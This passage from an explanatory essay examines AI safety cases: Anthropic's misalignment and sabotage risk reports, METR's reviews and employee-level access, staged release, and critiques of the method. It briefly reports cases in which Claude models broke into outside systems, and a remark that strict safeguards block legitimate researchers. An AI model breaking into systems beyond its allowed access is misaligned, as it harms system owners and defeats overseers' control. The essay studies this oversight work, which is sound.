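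Claim 3 is an example of convergence. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic rates severe pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line of evidence alone, but as "very unlikely" based on all four together.

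This step is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are largely independent. Suppose we start by thinking that the model is as likely to be misaligned as not, and that each line is four times as likely to look reassuring if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. Four independent reassuring lines then reduce the probability of misalignment to 1 in 257, or about 0.4%. If all four would miss the same kind of misalignment, they count as only one line and the probability is 20%. Some overlap seems likely, because experience with earlier models is reassuring only if someone would have noticed misalignment in them, and noticing it depends partly on similar behavioural assessments.

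In Reynolds's terms, the evidence from earlier models also concerns a different object. Anthropic recognises this problem and lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger. Claim 7 is the hardest to test, because no experiment can show that a list of threats is complete.

### METR's review and its limits

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

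thezvi sums up the outcome in a heading: METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. These are compatible, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But questions about the method matter for later reports. If Anthropic uses the same method for a more dangerous model, it may again find a low risk, this time wrongly.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also assessed separately whether Anthropic gave enough information and whether its analysis was rigorous. METR did not think the February 2026 Risk Report's section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the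 public report along the lines described in the updated review. A reader with only test scores could not have identified which inference needed fixing.

### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can examine evidence that a company won't publish, and they have less reason than the company to want a favourable answer. Preparing for them can also reveal problems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic found the last of the four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The February Risk Report covered Opus 4.6 but could not have taken the case into account, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

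Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six-member team has company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and don't need approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

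Giving evaluators better access doesn't necessarily give readers more evidence. In its separate assessment of how fast AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly because the details were commercially sensitive (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a fair reason to withhold them, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

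Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for this role. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

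Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR's freedom to publish answers part of the complaint, but the point about authority still applies, because METR can't overrule a bad decision, only inform the public about it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't send away, METR works at Anthropic's invitation.

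### Evidence from release itself

Tests before release can't include users, tasks or attacks that don't exist yet. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that models may develop capabilities that nobody detects until after deployment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*. A staged release limits the harm from such surprises by starting with few users and adding more only if the results are good.

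By the rule of three, after a stage with no serious failures, the next stage could still have up to 30 if it is ten times as large, or up to 6 if it is twice as large. The supplier of the advice line could therefore limit the plausible harm at each stage by expanding the service slowly, as long as early users resemble later ones.

*Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview to cybersecurity firms so that they could repair important software. Wider access would depend on how that went. The early access gave defenders time to prepare, but the firms' good behaviour was weak evidence about how others would use the model, because trusted firms that repair software are a poor sample of the public.

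Monitoring after release provides evidence about actual use and can reveal that an earlier sub-claim was false. Between its two Risk Reports, Anthropic discovered a gap in its safeguards that it had not known about in February. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic then revised its February rating for one category of risk. Reynolds suggests deciding in advance which parts of an argument to re-examine after which changes to the system. If the supplier replaces model A, it has to test the answers again, but it can keep its list of dangerous errors and its evidence about how quickly advisers reply.

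Reynolds also warns that monitoring is no substitute for testing before release, because users are then exposed to the failures it detects. The risk starts before public release. In its misalignment argument, Anthropic considers outside use less likely to lead to a catastrophe than use within the company. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well. A case for starting a training run can't rely on tests of the finished model, so it has to rely on evidence from earlier models, the planned safeguards and the conditions under which the developer would stop.

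### Whether such arguments settle anything

Critics object that a safety case can make a judgement look like a calculation. Someone has to choose the tolerable risk, decide what "unlikely" means and declare the list of threats complete. A company under pressure to release a model may make each of these choices in its own favour. In other industries, people have written safety cases for systems they already believed were safe. After a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in 2006 and 14 people died, an official inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

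Anthropic's scaling policy, which requires the Risk Reports, relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", and the company can also rewrite it at any time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi therefore concludes that the policy's central principle is trust. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and argued that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees, because people who are determined to get around a rule will find a way.

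A written argument for deployment still depends on judgement, as critics say, but so does a decision made without one, and the written argument gives outsiders more to examine. METR could question particular parts of Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had written it down. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admits being wrong to doubt Anthropic's risk reports, which have disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company could have kept to itself.

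Defenders add that waiting can also do harm. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a reply reprinted by thezvi that the company probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result, but that many companies secured their systems in the meantime. He also says that Anthropic's strict biological safeguards block legitimate researchers. If the advice line would prevent 50 evictions in every million conversations and cause 5, each month of delay would do tenants more harm than good. But the supplier would also need evidence that it would prevent 50, ideally from a trial with tenants.

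This comparison works best when mistakes do limited harm and the operator can correct them. The supplier can withdraw the advice line after one bad answer and try to help the tenant who received it. If a single failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the developer can't count on learning from it, so the argument for release has to be much stronger.
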